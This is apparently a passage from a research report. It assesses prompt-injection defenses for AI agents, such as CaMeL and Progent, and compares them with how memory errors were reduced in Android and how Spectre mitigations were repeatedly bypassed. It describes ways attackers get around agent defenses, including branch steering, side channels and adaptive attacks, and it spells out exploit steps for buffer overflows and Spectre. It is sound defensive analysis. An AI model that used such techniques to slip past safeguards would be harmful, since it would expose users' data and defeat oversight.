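*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo makes any defense that holds the agent to its original plan look better than it is, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. All 60 tasks written for *AgentDyn* require one. They also contain harmless third-party instructions that the agent has to follow, such as a notice on a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first.

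| Defense | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o) | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting (GPT-4o) | 55% | 28% |
| Progent (GPT-4o) | 7% | 2% |
| CaMeL (GPT-4o) | 0% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign (Llama 70B) | 55% | 9% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Progent completed at most 25%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Progent's rules became less accurate as the number of tools grew, and over a long task it eventually blocked nearly everything the agent needed. The low attack success rates for these two systems are weak evidence that they are secure, since an agent that can't finish the user's task will seldom finish the attacker's either.

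The benchmark consists entirely of tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so CaMeL's score of zero isn't an estimate of how it would do in an office. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which may have removed the usual way to handle an exception. How much a fixed plan limits a business depends on how many of its tasks need a change of plan. Costa and colleagues, who use a broader definition, classify more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as dependent on data the agent reads along the way.

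Meta-SecAlign looks like the best compromise in the table, and Li and colleagues consider it more practical than the alternatives. But they tested with a simple, fixed attack that they describe as weak against the newest models. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat Meta-SecAlign.

### What an attacker can still do

One way to handle a plan that may need to change is to write all the branches in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this to agents that look at a screen and click. The trusted model writes a plan that covers every screen it expects, and a separate model reports which of them has appeared. An attacker can't add steps to the plan, but can change what is on the screen so that the agent takes the branch the attacker prefers, such as one that leads to a malicious website. The paper calls this branch steering and reports that upfront planning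 needs additional defenses against it.

Steps that every policy allows can still do harm. If the user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, an injection in a calendar entry can rewrite the schedule, even though it can't change the recipient. An injection can also produce a misleading summary that the user then acts on, without any tool call. The CaMeL paper explicitly leaves that problem out of scope.

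Private information can leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. Suppose a plan loads an outside web page once for every unpaid bill. The page's owner can count the visits and learn how many bills there are, although no tool call contains that number. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one that works through indirect dependencies like this and another in which an attacker deliberately triggers an error. FIDES has a similar gap, which Costa and colleagues left open because closing it would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

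All of these designs depend on somebody labeling data correctly or writing the right rules. They normally treat the user's own words as trusted, so if the user pastes in a paragraph from an attacker's website, any injection in it is trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Progent's rules come from a language model, which can get them wrong even without an attack. Progent's solver detects when a new rule grants more permission, but it cannot determine whether the task requires that permission.

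When the rules don't settle a case, most of these systems ask the user. A user may think about the question if it comes up once a week, but will probably start clicking yes without thinking if it comes up forty times a day.

### Use in commercial products

Models trained to rank their inputs reached the market early. Chen and colleagues describe OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy" as a generalization of StruQ, with separate levels for the developer, the user and tool outputs, and report that OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. Existing attacks still scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 against that model on two benchmarks cited by Narisetty and colleagues.

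There is less evidence about the designs outside the model. Shi and colleagues have run Progent with LangChain and with OpenAI's agent-building kit, and Narisetty and colleagues considered the problem of adding such checks to existing agents solved "at least in prototype". This work shows that companies could install the checks, but not how many have done so or how often their customers switch them off. Li and colleagues judged in early 2026 that nearly all existing defenses were far from ready for real use. Researchers were also still extending CaMeL to common setups it was not built for. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), for example, deals with systems of several agents, in which an injection planted in a database can pass from one agent to the next.

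### Which tasks get a structural fix

Whether these designs count as a structural fix depends on the task. The table assumes that the labels and the software outside the model are correct.

| Task | What software can fix in advance | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Show a customer the link to their last order | The whole action | Nothing, if the model never reads the result |
| Send today's schedule to a named manager | The steps and the recipient | Change the text of the schedule |
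| Send the report to the address in an email | The steps | Supply another address, which a policy or the user has to catch |
| Create an event if an email asks for a meeting | The steps on each branch | Cause or prevent the event, and choose its details |
| Work through the to-do list in an email | The first step | Ask for further steps, which somebody has to approve |

For the first four tasks, designs like CaMeL are a structural fix for one important class of attack, in which untrusted text makes the agent take an action that was never part of the task. Like parameterized queries, they block this attack however persuasive the injection is. Their protection against bad values is only as good as the policy that checks those values. For the to-do list, where the email has to supply the plan, these designs are only mitigations.

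Unlike the SQL fix, these designs also limit what the software can do. An agent with a fixed plan loses the ability to respond to what it finds, which is often the reason for using an agent. A company that sells an invoice sorter can accept that limit today, but one whose selling point is that customers can say "deal with my inbox" would have to sell a different product.

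## How were memory errors reduced in software that could not be replaced at once?

Google achieved the best-documented reduction in Android, its phone operating system, by leaving most of the old code in place and writing more and more of the new code in languages that prevent memory errors. These errors fell from 76% of Android's reported vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. Before this change, the industry had spent decades mostly trying to make memory errors harder to exploit.

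### How a buffer overflow works

A program that asks for a name might set aside 16 bytes of memory for it, enough for 16 letters. This space is a buffer. Close by, the program keeps a return address, which tells the processor where to continue once the current function has finished. The classic attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends 60 bytes instead of a short name.
2. The program copies them into the buffer without checking the length. The first 16 bytes fill the buffer, and the rest overwrite whatever comes next, including the return address.
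3. The function finishes, and the processor jumps to the address that the attacker has written there.
4. That address points into the attacker's own input, which contains machine code. The processor runs it with all of the program's permissions.

Other memory errors work differently. In a use-after-free, for example, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. By then, the memory may hold data that an attacker supplied.

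C and C++ permit memory errors. As Farrow (2019) points out, a programmer can use an array index far beyond the end of the array. Leaving out the bounds check saves a little time on every access, and direct control of memory is useful for writing operating systems. Memory errors account for 65 to 70% or more of the vulnerabilities reported to major operating system and browser vendors that rely on such languages, according to van Oorschot (2023), in *Memory Errors and Memory Safety*.

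Tools that enforce memory safety in existing C and C++ code have long been available, and in *Memory Safe C/C++* the computer scientist Regehr asked why companies weren't using them. The tools slow software down, and the slowdown may have cost companies more than the vulnerabilities did. Or companies may only have acted as if it did, because the cost of the slowdown would come immediately and that of the vulnerabilities later. The tools might also crash or raise false alarms, and some of the resistance could be inertia. Rewriting the code in another language was harder still, since it would occupy engineers for years.

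### Making the errors harder to exploit

Vendors therefore added mitigations that left the faulty code alone. Attackers found a way around each one.

| Mitigation | How it works | How attackers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | Puts a secret value before the return address and checks it before the function ends | Read the secret through another flaw, or overwrite data that the canary doesn't guard |
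| Non-executable memory | Makes the processor refuse to run code from areas meant for data | Chain together fragments of the program's own code |
| Address randomization | Loads code at an unpredictable location | Leak one address and calculate the others |
| Memory tagging | Gives each block of memory a tag that a pointer must match | Guess the tag, or leak it through a side channel |

Memory tagging is the newest of these methods. Arm's version has only 16 possible tags, so an attacker who guesses at random is right about once in 16 tries, but a wrong guess can crash the program and expose the attack. Apple built a stricter form into the iPhone 17 in 2025.

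The mitigations made attacks harder, and an attacker now usually needs several flaws where one used to be enough. But they did not stop determined attackers. In 2021 Apple had to issue an urgent update for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, one of them a use-after-free in its web engine, according to the security blog Educated Guesswork. Mitigations also slow programs down and use battery and memory. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) says this overhead sometimes prevents vendors from deploying mitigations.

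Companies also searched for the errors. Fuzzing, the main automated method, feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Google (2024) reported that its free fuzzing service had helped developers find and fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects. But developers kept writing new errors in the same languages, and fuzzing can't prove that none remain.

### Safe languages for new code

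Rust, a language that gives programmers about as much control as C++, prevents most memory errors before the program runs. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use the memory after its owner has released it. The compiler often can't determine in advance whether an array index will be in range, so it adds a check that stops the program if the index is too high. Programmers must put operations that the compiler can't verify, such as calls to a C library, inside a block marked "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

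Android's developers began to favor memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. At first they mostly used Java and Kotlin, and they later adopted Rust for low-level components. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most of the new code was memory-safe. The shift was gradual, and the policy did not ban memory-unsafe languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) shows that Google's own Android developers were still adding nearly as much C++ as Rust in 2025, after subtracting deleted lines.

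| Year | Share of Android vulnerabilities due to memory errors | Number of memory-error vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2020 | Above 70% | – |
| 2021 | Above 70% | – |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
| 2023 | Between 24% and 36% | Slightly more than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | Below 20% | – |

The entries for 2020 and 2021 are the least certain because they come from a written description of a chart that also plots new unsafe code, and the description doesn't clearly separate the two sets of data. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of memory-error vulnerabilities fell by 84% while their share fell by 68%, so the share didn't shrink merely because Google was finding more flaws of other kinds.

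The remaining memory errors are still disproportionately dangerous. Google (2022) reported that they made up 36% of the vulnerabilities in Android's 2022 security bulletins but 86% of the critical ones.

### Does old code grow safer?

The fall in Android's memory errors is surprisingly large, given that most of its code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google attributes it to the age of the code. Developers and researchers gradually find and fix the flaws in code they keep working on, so most flaws are in new or recently changed code. If flaw lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of λ years, the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/λ).

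With Google's figure of 2.5 years for λ, the average lifetime of a flaw, about 14% of flaws would remain after five years, so new code would have 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A large study of open-source software gives a ratio of 3.4, which implies an average lifetime of about four years. Either way, writing the next component in Rust prevents far more flaws than rewriting one that is five years old. Google also simulated a growing codebase whose new development moved to safe languages over ten years. By the end of the simulation, memory errors had fallen sharply even though the total amount of unsafe code had grown.

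Code becomes safer with age only if developers keep maintaining it. Someone has to find and fix each flaw, and the phone's owner has to install the update.

Earlier research gives the theory mixed support. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reviews a study by Ozment and Schechter, who followed the OpenBSD operating system through 15 releases and found that reports of vulnerabilities in its original code became less frequent. But Rescorla's study of two web servers found that discoveries continued at a roughly constant rate, as one would expect if the supply of vulnerabilities was far from exhausted.

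Researchers also cannot measure a flaw's lifetime until somebody finds it. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster*, quotes an account of how Claude Opus 4.6 found severe vulnerabilities in some of the most heavily fuzzed software, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades. If the average lifetime is 2.5 years, only about one flaw in 3,000 should last 20 years, and if it is four years, about one in 150 should. A few very old flaws therefore fit the theory, but if AI tools find many, old code is less safe than Google's curve implies. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that government contractors and exploit dealers may already know of old flaws that are new to the public, because they have searched the same software for more than twenty years.

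This year's discoveries could test the theory. Securin, a security vendor, reports in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* that memory corruption accounts for 50.1% of the weaknesses found by AI, compared with 18.4% across all CVEs published in 2026. Android's monthly bulletins have also grown, to 129 fixes in March (CyberScoop) and 216 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*). But these totals don't show how old the flaws were or how many were memory errors. They are also hard to compare with earlier months because, since July 2025, Google has held fixes for less dangerous flaws for quarterly releases, according to heise online's *Patchday Android*.

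### How much of the fall was due to safe languages?

Android had no control group, and while its developers were changing languages, Google also introduced a hardened memory allocator (the component that hands out memory to programs), put error detectors on phones and extended its fuzzing. Google acknowledged that the correlation might not be causal and that other factors might have contributed. Its main argument for crediting the languages is that other projects adopted the same tools without seeing a similar change. That is reasonable evidence, but Google did not name the projects or publish the comparison. The number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look for them, and Google described the number reported in 2023 as unusually high.

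The comparison between languages is more direct. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-error vulnerabilities per million lines. Google had found one in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. One case is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but even if Google had missed four or five others by chance, the rate would be only about one per million, roughly a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. The true difference could be smaller, because researchers have had less time to search the Rust code and Google chose which components to write in Rust, but only a very large bias could explain all of it.

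The one Rust vulnerability was a buffer overflow in an image decoder called CrabbyAVIF, in code marked unsafe. Google caught it before release. The hardened allocator had surrounded the memory with guard pages, which crash a program that tries to access them, so the overflow was already impossible to exploit. Mitigations are still useful for the few errors that get past the compiler.

Rust also saved Google's developers work. They spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. A structural fix is much more likely to spread if it saves its users work than if they have to put up with it.

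### Rewriting old code with AI

Google advised leaving old code alone on the assumption that rewriting it was expensive. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much cheaper rewrite. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, consisted largely of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, as in C. In May 2026 Sumner used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to translate it into Rust in 11 days. This cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, but Willison (2026) found signs of the new version inside a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code, so it is in real use.

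About 4% of Bun's new Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and the compiler checks the other 96% for memory safety. The memory-safe share of Bun as a whole is smaller, because the port left about 20% of Bun's code in C++ and Bun also includes several large C and C++ libraries. One of those libraries is the engine that runs JavaScript, so a malicious script would reach it first.

Errors can also occur where Rust calls code written in another language. In one draft, the Rust code called a C library to close a connection, then freed memory the library was still using. The code compiled because Rust can't check what a C library does with memory. A second copy of Claude, told to assume the code was wrong, caught the mistake. The port also carried over an indexing error from the Zig code. Rust's bounds check stopped the program, whereas the old version for macOS and Linux, built without such checks,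 would have written past the end of the array.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. It depended on a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a different language from Bun itself, so the same tests could run on both versions. Many old programs have no comparable test suite. Where good tests exist, though, the case for rewriting is stronger than it was in 2024, because AI has made rewriting cheaper and old flaws easier to find.

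### How far the case carries over to agents

Android's policy for new code suits companies that sell agents. A company could start immediately, without first rebuilding its existing features, by requiring every new feature to use one of the designs that set an agent's steps before the agent reads untrusted text. The number of unsafe features would at least stop growing.

The old features, however, would not become safer with age. Fixing memory errors leaves fewer of them in old code, but blocking one wording of a prompt injection leaves countless others that work just as well. A better model may lower the attack success rate for old and new features alike, but it would not remove the flaw. So while Google could leave most of its C++ in place, a company would have to restrict or withdraw its old features on a schedule. Until it did, an attacker could ignore a well-designed new feature and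 go through an old one with access to the same mailbox.

Agents also lack a tested equivalent of Rust for open-ended tasks. Rust can do nearly everything C++ can, with only a small share of the code marked as unsafe. The designs that constrain agents suit predictable tasks, but not ones where the plan has to change along the way. Developers could similarly mark the points where untrusted text may influence an agent's action, so that reviewers could concentrate on those. This would help with an invoice sorter that has one or two such points, but less with an assistant that handles whatever arrives in an inbox, because nearly every step would be marked.

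This obstacle remains even when rewriting takes little effort. The Bun port had a clear target because the new program had to behave exactly like the old one. But making an open-ended agent safe means changing what it does when it reads an instruction in an email, and the old agent's tests can't be used to determine which of those instructions it should still follow.

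## Why do processors still leak data through speculative execution?

Processors still leak data through speculative execution because the leaks come from guessing ahead, which gives processors much of their speed. Manufacturers removed Meltdown, one of the original flaws, from new chips with almost no loss of performance. They have not found a way to do the same for Spectre without slowing chips too much, so they rely on mitigations, which researchers keep getting around. In August 2026, an attack called Interrupt Injection bypassed Linux's default defenses on an AMD processor.

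### Four lines of correct code

A processor runs instructions much faster than it can fetch data from main memory. When a program reaches a decision that depends on data still on its way, the processor predicts the outcome from what happened there before and carries on. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, an MIT thesis, gives the standard example of code that leaks when the prediction is wrong:

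```
if (index < array_size) {
    int v = array2[array1[index] * 256];
    ...
}
```

The first line checks that `index` falls inside `array1`. The second reads a value from `array1`, multiplies it by 256 and uses the result as a position in `array2`. Suppose this code is in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can read all of the computer's memory. Any program can ask the kernel to run it and can choose the index. Spectre variant 1 then works like this:

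1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid indexes, which trains the branch predictor to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker pushes `array_size` out of the cache, the processor's small, fast memory. The next check will have to wait for main memory.
3. The attacker calls the code with an index far past the end of `array1`, chosen so that the read lands on a secret byte. While the processor waits for `array_size`, it assumes that the check will pass and runs the second line. If the secret byte is 83, the code for the letter S, the processor loads element 21,248 of `array2` into the cache.
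4. `array_size` arrives and the check fails. The processor discards `v`, and the program continues as if the second line had never run, but the loaded element stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures which of the 256 possible elements is now quick to reach. The difference is a few nanoseconds, and it reveals the number 83.

The attacker can then repeat this for the next byte. The code has no bug, because it checks the index before using it. A memory-safe language like Rust would add the same check automatically, and the processor would speculate past that check too.

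Variant 2 targets indirect branches, which are jumps to an address the program computes as it runs. The attacker trains the processor to predict the wrong address, so the kernel speculatively jumps to another piece of its own code that leaks data in the same way.

### Why new chips could fix Meltdown

In Meltdown, the attacker's own program tries to read kernel memory directly. Operating systems used to list the kernel's memory in every program's page table, the map the processor uses to locate data in memory, and mark it as off limits. Vulnerable processors read the data first and enforced the restriction slightly later. By the time the processor stopped the program, it had already speculatively executed instructions that used the forbidden byte and left a trace in the cache.

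Most of the vulnerable processors came from Intel, with some from IBM and Arm. AMD's processors did not speculate in this way, and Intel's later designs stopped doing so. Customers lost nothing from the change, because legitimate programs don't need data they have no permission to read.

The data read in a Spectre attack has no marking that the processor could enforce to block the read. In the four-line example, the kernel has permission to read the secret byte, and only the program's own check shows that this read is a mistake. The processor can't compute the result of the check until `array_size` arrives. It could wait at every such check, but programs make them constantly. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, 2021) notes that putting a barrier at every conditional branch to force this wait has a big impact on performance.

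Behrens measured how much processors slow down without just one kind of speculation, a shortcut that lets them read from memory before finishing an earlier write. An attack called Speculative Store Bypass exploits this shortcut. Turning it off slowed one benchmark by as much as 34%, and the slowdown tended to be larger on newer chips. Linux leaves the shortcut on for most programs because the attack is difficult and the defense slows programs too much.

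### The main mitigations

Operating systems dealt with Meltdown on existing chips by giving the kernel its own page table, so that a user program's table no longer lists most of the kernel's memory. The processor must switch tables each time a program calls the kernel and again when the call returns. On the two vulnerable Intel chips that Behrens tested, each switch took about 200 cycles, while the instruction that enters the kernel took fewer than 50.

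Retpolines protect against variant 2. A compiler replaces each indirect branch with a short sequence that reaches the same address through a return instruction. Any speculation along the way reaches a harmless dead end, so the attacker's training of the branch predictor has no effect. The sequence added 13 to 50 cycles to each branch, depending on the chip.

A predictor barrier erases the data a processor uses to predict indirect branches, so that one program can't influence predictions for the next. Running it took 5,573 cycles on an Intel server chip from 2014 and 836 on one from 2021. Software doesn't always use the barrier, even where it is available. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* names Google Chrome as the only program observed to enable it, and reports that programs handling passwords did not. The barrier also didn't work properly on some Intel processors until they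 received a microcode update, which changes the processor's built-in instructions.

Browsers have a harder problem, since they run code from many websites at once. If two sites share a process, they share its memory space, so a script from one site can try to read the other's data. Chrome introduced site isolation, which runs each site in its own process. The processor flaw remains, and a script can still make the processor speculate past a check, but the memory of its process should not contain another site's data.

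### What the mitigations cost

Behrens tested eight Intel and AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021. Each ran Linux with its default mitigations, which Behrens then turned off one by one.

On LEBench, a set of tests that call the kernel constantly, the mitigations slowed older Intel chips by more than 30% and the newest by less than 3%. Most of the improvement came from fixing Meltdown and a related group of flaws that leaked data from small buffers inside the processor. Newer chips don't have these flaws, so Linux can skip the defenses against them.

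On Octane 2, a JavaScript benchmark run in Firefox, the slowdown stayed near 20% across processor generations. Defenses against Spectre variant 1 caused about half of it. For example, Firefox adds an instruction before each array access that changes an out-of-range index to zero, which slowed the benchmark by about 4%. A similar check on object types slowed it by about 6%. Firefox couldn't drop these checks because the newest chips were still vulnerable to variant 1.

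The 20% figure is probably too high for later systems, because in January 2022 Linux stopped disabling the read shortcut by default for programs like Firefox. That change would have made JavaScript faster, but it removed a defense without fixing the flaw.

Programs that mostly calculate and rarely call the kernel usually lost less than 0.5% of their performance. How much customers had reason to care about the slowdown therefore varied widely with what they used their computers for.

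### One bypass after another

Behrens found the outlook in 2022 encouraging, because newly discovered attacks had either received quick hardware fixes or been mitigated with little loss of performance. Since then, researchers have repeatedly broken the defenses against Spectre variant 2. Trujillo and Yan describe much of this history in *TONTOU*.

| Defense | How researchers got around it | What vendors did next |
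|---|---|---|
| Retpolines | Retbleed (2022) made the return instructions themselves mispredict | Intel chips got a refill of the return predictor; AMD routed all kernel returns through one protected instruction |
| Separate predictions for kernel and user code | Branch History Injection (2022) manipulated the processor's record of recent branches | Intel advised clearing the record on entry to the kernel |
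| AMD's protected return | Inception (2023) planted a false return address after the cleanup | AMD introduced Safe RET, which cleans up just before every return |
| Clearing the branch record | Training Solo (2025) got the kernel to train the predictor against itself | Intel added more clearing and a new barrier instruction |

*Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) describes another attack on the separation of predictions. Recent Intel chips label each prediction with the privilege level of the code that produced it, so that a user program's predictions don't affect the kernel. But the predictor updates after a slight delay. If a program enters the kernel at the right moment, the processor can label the program's prediction as the kernel's. The attack worked on six generations of Intel processors and read kernel memory at 5.6 KiB per second on one of them.

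Intel released a microcode update. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reports that the update's effect on standard benchmarks was within the normal variation between runs. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* reports that the researchers measured a slowdown of up to 2.7% on one processor, and between 1.6% and 8.3% for software alternatives. Intel objected that microbenchmarks, which repeat one operation many times, don't reflect real work. Both sets of figures could be right, since the slowdown depends heavily on how often a program calls the kernel.

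In September 2025, a group at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack on cloud computers. It let a customer's virtual machine read the memory of the host program that manages virtual machines, at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 chip. Existing defenses protected the host's kernel better than they protected this program. Linux added a predictor barrier that runs before control passes from the virtual machine to the managing program.

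### Interrupt Injection

Trujillo and Yan noticed that most of these defenses clean or isolate the predictor at one moment, use it later, and rely on an attacker being unable to interfere in between.

When a function finishes, the processor predicts where to continue from a short list of recent calls. Safe RET puts a harmless address at the top of this list just before the return, leaving a gap of only two instructions. To get into the gap, the attacker uses timers, which any Linux program can set. When a timer goes off, the processor pauses its current work, runs a routine called an interrupt handler and then resumes. The attacker sets off timers repeatedly until one lands in the gap, and uses the older Inception attack to plant a false address while the handler runs. Safe RET has already done its work by the time the kernel resumes, so the false address stays in place and the next return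 speculatively jumps to code that leaks data.

On an AMD Zen 2 processor with Linux's default mitigations, this attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second, with about 92% accuracy. Copying the test machine's 16 GB of memory at that speed would take about a century, so an attacker has to know what to look for. Trujillo and Yan searched for the file that holds the hashed administrator password and found it in 5 of 10 attempts, which took 18 minutes on average. Finding where Linux had placed the kernel's memory took about nine more minutes. Branch Privilege Injection read memory about a thousand times faster, though on a different chip.

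The evidence for other processors is weaker. In a test module the researchers added, interrupts caused the kernel to mispredict in 0.037% of attempts on one Intel chip and 0.22% on another. They did not build a complete attack that stole data from an Intel machine. On AMD's Zen 4, the basic test produced no mispredictions.

The researchers reported the behavior to AMD and Intel in February 2026, and both companies confirmed it. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026), published on August 6, lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and attributes the problem to the way Linux implements Safe RET. AMD told the researchers that it planned a kernel patch. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026), published four days later, treats the behavior as related to attacks that existing guidance covers and offers no further mitigation. It also reports that Intel has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors.

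Neither response is entirely convincing. AMD is right that changing Linux can close this gap, but Safe RET exists because AMD's processors can mispredict, and Trujillo and Yan credit AMD with introducing that defense. Intel has a reasonable case for waiting because nobody has shown a complete attack on its chips. But its guidance doesn't mention interrupts, and the defenses that Linux enables by default did not prevent the mispredictions. Clearing the branch record once more after each interrupt might even help an attacker on older Intel chips by making the predictor's state the same every time.

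### Cloudflare's choice in 2021

The internet company Cloudflare had to weigh isolation against speed and cost in Workers, a service that runs customers' small JavaScript programs on servers close to the customers' visitors. To keep the service fast and cheap, Cloudflare puts thousands of customers' programs in a single process and relies on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, to keep them apart. V8 stops a program from reading another customer's data in the normal way, but Spectre can get past that kind of barrier.

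Cloudflare tried to stop attackers from measuring time, because giving every Worker its own process, as Chrome does for websites, would have added too much overhead. It froze the clock while a Worker was calculating and limited each Worker to one thread, since an attacker could use a second thread as a clock.

Researchers from Cloudflare, Graz University of Technology and elsewhere tested whether this was enough. Their attack got the time from another server and repeated each measurement until the difference became visible. It leaked 120 bits per hour with the time server on the same machine and no other load. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) described these conditions as ideal and argued that a real attack would probably be too slow to be interesting. The company still considered the attack a problem and added a detector.

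The detector counts how often the processor mispredicts branches while running a Worker, because a Spectre attack has to cause many mispredictions. If the count looks suspicious, Cloudflare moves the Worker to its own process. A false alarm does little harm because the Worker keeps running in the new process, so Cloudflare could use a fairly sensitive detector. In the 2021 tests, the false-positive rate was 0.61% and the detector slowed the service by about 2%.

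The 2021 paper stated that this approach was statistically as secure as giving every tenant a separate process, "fully mitigating Spectre attacks between multiple tenants". Cloudflare's own post the same month was more cautious, repeating that there was no known complete defense against Spectre. The detector had caught the researchers' attack and every other sample they tried, but these attacks already existed, and nobody had yet designed a fast one to evade it.

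### The attack that the detector missed

In 2024 and early 2025, Cloudflare's staff and researchers at the University of Edinburgh put a login token in a Worker they controlled and used another Worker on the live service to steal it, at up to 12 bits per second with 99% accuracy. That was 360 times as fast as the earlier attack. At that speed, a 200-character token would take a little over two minutes to read, compared with more than 13 hours before.

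*A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, by Schwarzl and Pedersen, reports that the attacking Worker could usually get Cloudflare to start the victim in the same process just by requesting the victim's web address. The attacker kept a connection open to a server that supplied the time. To make the signal large enough to measure, the attack arranged its memory accesses so that a single item caused a long run of slow reads if it was in the cache and a long run of fast reads if it was not.

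The detector failed for two reasons. It moved a suspicious Worker only after the Worker had finished running, and the attackers used a Cloudflare feature that let their Worker run for more than 20 hours. It also divided the number of mispredictions by a measure of how much code the Worker was using. The attack's constant messages to the time server raised that measure, so the attack looked like an ordinary program with a lot of network traffic.

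*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls both problems fundamental limitations of this kind of detection. That seems too strong for the first, since Cloudflare could check Workers while they run and has since changed the detector to deal with long-running ones. The second is harder to fix because the attacker writes the program that the detector measures and can add harmless activity until its measurements look normal.

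The published speed is close to a best case. The researchers ran their tests at night on a lightly loaded server, and heavier traffic slows the attack. But an attacker can choose where to run it, and Schwarzl and Pedersen suggest an Australian data center during European business hours.

Cloudflare then strengthened isolation inside the shared process by deploying memory protection keys in September 2025. This processor feature blocks access to a region of memory unless the running code holds the matching key. Thousands of Workers share about 12 keys, so if the keys were assigned randomly, an attempt to read another Worker's memory would fail about 92% of the time. Corry and Gupta's *Safe in the sandbox* explains how Cloudflare improved on this by assigning keys in rotation, so that only Workers more than 32 GiB apart in memory can share one.

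Cloudflare also adopted V8's sandbox, which removes most of the full memory addresses that the attack relied on. These changes block the demonstrated attack, but Schwarzl and Pedersen say that neither is a complete defense against Spectre. According to its *Security model*, Cloudflare also runs some riskier Workers in private processes. After five years, the company has moved much closer to the isolation it had tried to avoid, though it still doesn't give every customer a separate process.

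### Known attacks in the real world

No publicly confirmed attack has used Spectre or Meltdown to steal a victim's data. In May 2025, Intel said it was not aware of any real-world exploits of this whole class of flaws. Cloudflare found no signs that anyone had used the newer attack against its customers in the previous three years.

Both companies would rather report no attacks than many, and an attack of this kind leaves little evidence. The processor discards the forbidden read, so ordinary logs don't record it. Cloudflare's detector, the tool most likely to detect such an attack, had missed the company's own test. Even so, no victim is known after eight years of close attention from researchers, so successful attacks are probably rare. Most criminals have easier options. The group behind the MOVEit thefts, for example, used SQL injection, which requires no knowledge of processors.

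### What the processor case suggests for agents

The processor industry's record shows that customers will accept a structural flaw for years if fixing it would slow their computers too much. AI agents are in a similar position because people want them to act on what they read, but the conditions that made Spectre tolerable don't apply to agents.

A Spectre attacker normally has to run code on the victim's machine. Researchers have demonstrated the attack over a network, but it was slow. The attacker also needs expert knowledge of undocumented hardware, and often has to tailor the code to a particular processor and operating system version. Prompt injection only requires getting an agent to read text, which can be an ordinary sentence in a job application. The absence of known Spectre victims is therefore no reason to expect attackers to leave agents alone.

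Spectre also leaks data a little at a time, so any measure that slows the leak helps the defender. If an attacker can read only 120 bits per hour, the secret may change before they finish reading it. An agent that obeys an injected instruction can send a whole file in one step, which gives the defender no such delay.

Isolation by trust level is more useful for agents. Chrome keeps other sites' data out of a script's process because a malicious script may be able to read everything there. David C's advice to assume the worst of any injection implies the same for agents, so an agent that reads mail from strangers would have no access to the payroll system. This isolation is harder for agents than for browsers because websites rarely need each other's data, while people often use an agent to combine their mail, files and calendar.

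Both cases also support keeping secrets out of reach. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (Varda, Pai and Gupta) describes a Cloudflare feature that adds a password to an agent's request after the request has left the agent. A prompt injection can't make the agent reveal a password it never had, although it might still get the agent to misuse the account. This doesn't work for a confidential email that the agent has to read to answer it.

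Cloudflare's experience suggests that relying on a detector to spot prompt injections is risky. Its detector worked on known attacks but failed against a new one designed by people who understood it, much like the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. Cloudflare's response to an alarm is still worth copying. It kept the suspicious Worker running with less access to its neighbors, so false alarms did little harm. An agent that reads something suspicious could similarly lose permission to send mail or spend money for the rest of the task. That would make a sensitive detector's false alarms less disruptive, but it wouldn't stop the attacks that the detector misses.

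Varda and colleagues recommend using Workers to run code written by AI agents, on the same shared system that the Spectre attack targeted. They also warn that a malicious user could easily get a model to write harmful code. Prompt injection could therefore let an attacker run code on the shared system, as Spectre requires, although someone would still have to work out the attack itself. Developers can block internet access for agent-written code, which would also cut off a Spectre attack from its outside clock unless a tool the code can call provides the time.

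## What happened when Meltdown and Spectre had to be disclosed without a full fix?

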